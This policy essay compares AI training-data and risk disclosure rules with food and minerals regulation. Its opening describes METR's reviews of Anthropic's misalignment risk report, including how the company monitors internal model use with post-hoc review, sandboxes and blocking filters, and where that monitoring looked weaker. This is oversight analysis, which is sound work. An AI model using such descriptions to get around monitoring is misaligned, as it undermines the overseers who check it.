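Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, with parts redacted. In it, the company argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims it did not intend, was low. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use, through automated review after the fact, isolated test environments and filters that block some actions. The report also includes an assessment by Claude, but this is not an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

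METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument using the unredacted report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave less credit to the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some of the examples Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too confident, even if every sentence in it was true.

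Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, so they could judge Anthropic's account of its monitoring but could not examine the monitoring itself. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review or redact anything in it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers have to take that on trust from a document Anthropic could have blocked. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

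METR had much more access for its next reviews, in November. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

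The extra access made less difference to the public. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect secrets that might help its competitors move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An earlier pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had needed few important redactions. Outsiders can see which of the companion study's conclusions rest on hidden evidence, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and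 METR reported that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

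## Which lessons from food and minerals carry over to AI?

METR could examine Anthropic's evidence only on terms that Anthropic had accepted. Regulators of food and minerals have dealt with similar problems for longer, and their experience suggests five lessons for AI. Lawmakers should require disclosure whether or not the process leaves a trace in the product, make it a disadvantage for firms not to know how their products are made, check at the few points that most of the supply passes through, keep the checker independent of the firm, and have someone review firms' claims that information must stay secret. But these lessons come from physical goods, and language models differ from physical goods in ways that weaken some of them.

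### Traces in the product

USDA based its decision on whether refined oil needed a label on a laboratory test, which exempted many of the foods in which Americans eat engineered crops. Relying on tests of the finished product would be a worse mistake for AI. Tests of whether a model trained on a particular text miss most of the texts it trained on, and the model carries no trace of how its developer monitored staff or how the people who labelled its training data were treated. Shen and colleagues cite reports that Kenyan labellers did traumatising work without job security, yet California's twelve disclosure items include nothing about who labelled the data or on what terms.

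Looking at the product still makes sense because researchers don't yet understand how the choice of training data shapes a model's behaviour, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Meta trained its Galactica model on carefully selected scientific papers, and it still invented false science. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool would learn more from the tool's error rates for different groups of patients than from a list of its training data.

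That is right for buyers, who mostly care what a model does. It doesn't help a novelist who wants to know whether a developer paid for her book, because training on a licensed copy produces the same model as training on a pirated one. Product tests also go out of date faster for AI than for food, since developers keep changing their models after release. According to Popular AI, California requires a new training data summary when an update, including retraining or fine-tuning, materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. But a developer can loosen a model's safeguards without retraining, and a summary of training data would not show that change.

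### The cost of not knowing

A phone company that cannot trace its tantalum may lawfully say so, and most companies that investigate report that they cannot. An AI developer has less excuse for not knowing what went into its model, because it usually trains the model itself and can use its logs to identify the training files.

Developers have shown that they can disclose the sources of their training data when they want to. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report from a US Commerce Department agency, compares two models that Meta released in 2023. For the first, LLaMA, Meta published a breakdown by source, including 67 per cent from a filtered collection of web pages and 4.5 per cent from the code-sharing site GitHub. For Llama 2, a few months later, it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA adds that such differences make it hard for a reader to tell whether a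 developer is hiding something or doesn't know.

Good records don't guarantee full disclosure. In September 2026, a federal judge in California doubted Meta's list of the magazines it had trained on, which named nine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

The lesson works less well for facts that developers never had. Their logs may show that they downloaded a web page, but not who owns the photograph on it. Copyright begins as soon as someone creates a work, so no register lists every owner. In June 2026 California legislators were considering AB 412, a bill to make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), a critical article on a technology news site, objects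 that much of this information does not exist and that nobody could realistically obtain it. A fairer rule would penalise developers for not knowing what their own logs would show, such as web addresses, dates and suppliers, but accept "could not determine" as an answer on ownership.

Developers that build on someone else's model have a similar problem. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the European summary for Bielik, a model that the open project SpeakLeash made by training a Mistral model further. Mistral had published no summary at the time, so SpeakLeash could describe only its own additions. In *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that the law should not require such developers to provide information about a base model they did not train. The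 European soybean rules, under which each seller passes a written statement to the next, suggest an answer. The developer of the base model would have to answer for its own data, and the developer who builds on it would name the model and describe what it added.

### How a rule can reward over-declaring

Penalizing firms for not knowing how their products are made can have a bad side effect, because a firm can also protect itself by declaring everything. American food companies did this with sesame, which about one person in 400 is allergic to, after Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring packaged foods to declare it from January 2023.

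A bakery that makes sesame buns and plain buns in the same building may face a recall or a lawsuit if stray seeds get into the plain buns. It could clean its equipment more thoroughly, but one industry representative compared this to asking bakers to remove all the sand from a beach. A "may contain sesame" warning doesn't excuse poor cleaning. But according to *Have a food allergy?*, from the consumer group CSPI, a company does not have to prevent stray traces of an allergen that it already lists as an ingredient. So some bakeries added a little sesame to the plain buns and declared it. The Los Angeles Times' *New label law has unintended effect* (2022) reports that, according to food industry experts, many manufacturers found this simpler and cheaper than keeping sesame out.

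Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling*, searched a database covering most branded food sold in the United States and found 240 products that added sesame between 2017 and 2024 and 182 that removed it. These numbers are small, since more than 95 per cent of the products they studied had contained sesame all along. But nearly 70 per cent of the additions were breads and buns, which are hard for an allergic person to avoid. The head of the FDA said the agency did not support the practice, but the FDA rejected a petition to ban it, according to the patient group Allergy & Asthma Network (2023).

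An AI developer can over-declare more easily than a bakery, because it doesn't have to add anything to its product. It can write, as Google has, that its data "may include" copyrighted material, which nobody can disprove. If the law punished omissions severely and ignored vague additions, every developer would probably write this, and readers would learn nothing from the answers. Asking for amounts would help, because a developer cannot answer "may include" when asked what share of its text came from books, the kind of figure Meta gave for LLaMA.

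### Where to check

Auditors go to smelters because a limited number of them process the metal from thousands of mines. The closest equivalent in AI is the developer, whose training run combines web pages, vendors' data and users' conversations. Only a few developers train the largest models, so even a small regulator could visit them all.

Smelting destroys the evidence of a metal's origin, so auditors have to check the ore and its papers beforehand. In the Lamex honey case, customs rejected the records partly because the auditor had sealed the drums four months late. AI developers would likewise need to finalize the record of their data before training starts. If a developer deposited a hash of each data file with a regulator at that point, it could not rewrite the list after being sued, though it could still leave a file off the list from the start.

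In the minerals trade, electronics companies could drop a smelter that failed its audit, which gave smelters a reason to cooperate. AI customers have few alternatives and are unlikely to force a developer to accept inspection, so the law would have to require it. Another difference is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can download the model and retrain it or remove its safeguards. A check on the developer would still cover how it trained the model, but not how other people use it.

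### Who does the checking

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly when the plants no longer chose or paid them and engineers rechecked their readings. AI developers still choose their outside reviewers, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. The conflict of interest is the same, so the lesson from Gujarat should carry over.

The method is harder to copy. The researchers in Gujarat could assign auditors at random because any competent auditor can measure dust in a chimney, and they could pay for accuracy because they could check it with a second reading. Few organisations can judge whether an unreleased model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and there is no second reading to check that judgement against. Guha and colleagues surveyed American agencies and found none with the position or the resources to audit AI.

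Parts of the system would still work for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could appoint the reviewer and decide which redactions to allow. A second inspector could also recheck training data by searching the same files and comparing results.

### What the fines can deter

A good checker deters lying only if p × F > G, where p is the chance of discovery, F is the penalty and G is the gain from lying. Suppose a developer trained on pirated books, and an honest summary would raise its chance of losing a $500 million copyright case by 2 percentage points. Hiding the books would then save it an expected $10 million. The table shows how likely discovery would have to be to make hiding them unprofitable, counting a euro as a dollar.

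| Rule and assumption | Penalty if caught | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013, one violation | $2,500 | No chance is high enough |
| California AB 2013, one violation for each of a million users | $2.5 billion | 0.4% |
| EU maximum, developer with €10 billion turnover | €300 million | 3.3% |
| EU, a tenth of that maximum | €30 million | 33% |
| EU maximum, developer with turnover under €500 million | €15 million | 67% |

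The size of California's penalty depends almost entirely on how a court would count violations, and AB 2013 sets no rule for counting them. If each model counts once, the fine is trivial. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law, Popular AI reports, so developers can't assume that nobody will check whether they comply.

The European fines are large enough to make developers publish a summary, because anyone can see when one is missing. That fits the rush of summaries around August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. A false summary is much harder to catch, since outsiders can rarely prove it wrong and the AI Office will not audit the training content. It would mostly be discovered through a whistleblower or a copyright lawsuit.

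California's safety law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above about $500 million. If a new model would raise the revenue of a company that size by 10 per cent, each week's delay costs it about $1 million. The fine might therefore deter the company from skipping a report, but not from concealing a finding that would delay the release for months.

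Shen and colleagues recommend naming one agency to enforce each law, giving it enough staff, and setting penalties that match the scale of the violation. A legislature could instead give firms less reason to hide information, for example by barring plaintiffs from using the summary as evidence. But that would make the summary much less useful to the writers and artists it is supposed to help.

### Claims of secrecy

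When fracking companies could declare their own trade secrets, they withheld a growing share of ingredients. Wyoming required a regulator to approve each claim, and the court order against xAI suggests what an AI regulator could ask for. According to PPC Land, courts in the Ninth Circuit expect a company to describe its trade secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. The judge called xAI's account "generalized, abstract", as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A developer that wants to black out part of a report could be required to meet the same standard in a private letter to the regulator.

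Reviewing developers' trade secret claims would take expertise that few regulators have. It also wouldn't settle which details to withhold for security reasons. A description of how a developer filters out instructions for making weapons may have little commercial value but still help someone get around the filter. The reviewer would need a separate test for such details, because the definition of a trade secret doesn't cover them.

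Fracking companies also withheld far less information when they could list all the chemicals in a well together without revealing the recipe for each product. The equivalent for AI would be a list of sources without their proportions. But proportions are the best protection against "may include" answers, so a compromise would be to publish the list and give the proportions to a regulator.

### Public summaries and confidential filings

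Guha and colleagues distinguish disclosure, which informs the public, from registration, which informs the government. AI laws now use both.

| Who needs it | Public summary | Confidential filing |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Lets them compare developers, but says little about how a model behaves | Helps only if the regulator acts on it |
| Rights holders | Gives them leads, such as a public dataset to search | Helps only if someone may answer their questions |
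| People concerned with safety | Lets researchers and staff challenge a claim, but leaves out sensitive details | Can include incidents and weak points, if the regulator has staff to read it |

Rights holders lose the most if everything is confidential, but a public summary doesn't help them much either, because they need to know whether a particular work was used. AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025) suggests that developers give their records to a trusted intermediary, possibly a piece of software, that reveals an item only to someone entitled to know. The French food blogger could submit a post and learn whether the developer had used it, without rivals seeing the rest of the records. The answer would be only as reliable as the records, and the intermediary would need a way to recognise edited copies.

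On safety, a filing with a regulator can go into more detail than a public summary. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the California law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has done it. This is a good argument for disclosure, but not necessarily to the public. The summary California requires must state whether the developer cleaned its data, but a developer can answer yes without saying what it removed. Publishing the full list could point malicious readers to the material, while an inspector could check it without that risk.

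Keeping a filing confidential does not necessarily protect it from a free speech challenge. Perault notes that in *NetChoice v. Bonta* the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to reports that companies made only to the government. The law in that case made companies assess how their services might harm children, and the court considered those assessments opinions. A rule that required companies to report facts, such as a count of tokens or a list of suppliers, would be easier to defend.

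### The case against mandates

Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure works when people can understand it, act on it and verify it. The current training data summaries do badly on all three, especially for ordinary buyers. Guha and colleagues also warn that disclosure can give lawmakers a politically easy substitute for measures that would reduce harm directly. It can also make behaviour worse. In studies, some advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest felt freer to give biased advice afterwards.

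A 2020 order required US federal agencies to publish lists of the ways they used AI. At most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. The customs agency refused to count its facial scanning as AI. Smaller agencies found it harder to comply than larger ones.

That last finding supports Perault's main complaint, that mandates burden small companies most. A large company has lawyers who can check every statement, while a start-up may have none, and either can be penalized for a mistake. Rules that vary from state to state multiply the work. Perault's firm invests in start-ups, and he gives no estimate of the cost, but his argument is plausible for any duty that takes roughly the same effort regardless of company size.

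The first European summaries are evidence against it. Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026 and found four documents labelled as summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss institute, SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had published none. The smaller developers published first, though they may have had the least to hide. Bria, for example, trained only on licensed data.

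Lawmakers can also exempt small firms without losing much disclosure. USDA's exemption for small manufacturers leaves out very few products. SB 53 spares small developers most of its duties, but AB 2013 does not. Perault would replace broad mandates with a short fact sheet from the developer of each base model, covering things like its release date, supported languages and benchmark scores. The sheet would be cheap to produce and useful to buyers, but it would do nothing for rights holders because hardly any of it concerns how the developer made the model.

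### Whether disclosure improves with use

In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Graham accepts many of these criticisms but argues that disclosure rules can take years or decades to work. The American financial reporting laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise company reports, and they left out railroads and banks. But investors used the reports and supported stronger rules, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on the reports, and Congress tightened the law after later crises. The AI Disclosures Project draws the same conclusion from accounting and road rules, and recommends starting with a small set of disclosures that can grow.

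The conflict minerals filings show that this doesn't happen automatically. After nine years, more than half of the companies that investigated still could not name a country of origin, and the SEC's staff had weakened the rule. People who read financial reports had money at stake, and they could sell their shares or sue over a false statement. Guha and colleagues add that analysts translate the reports into signals that ordinary investors can use. Few people depend on a conflict minerals report in that way.

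AI summaries have some readers of this kind, including copyright holders and the researchers who grade them. Blankvoort and colleagues asked the four developers to discuss their grades. Only the Swiss institute replied. It agreed with the criticisms and said it would take them into account in its next summary. The European form at least makes it possible to compare summaries. California has no standard form, and Shen and colleagues point out that the state's earlier privacy disclosures, which also lacked one, were judged "functionally useless".
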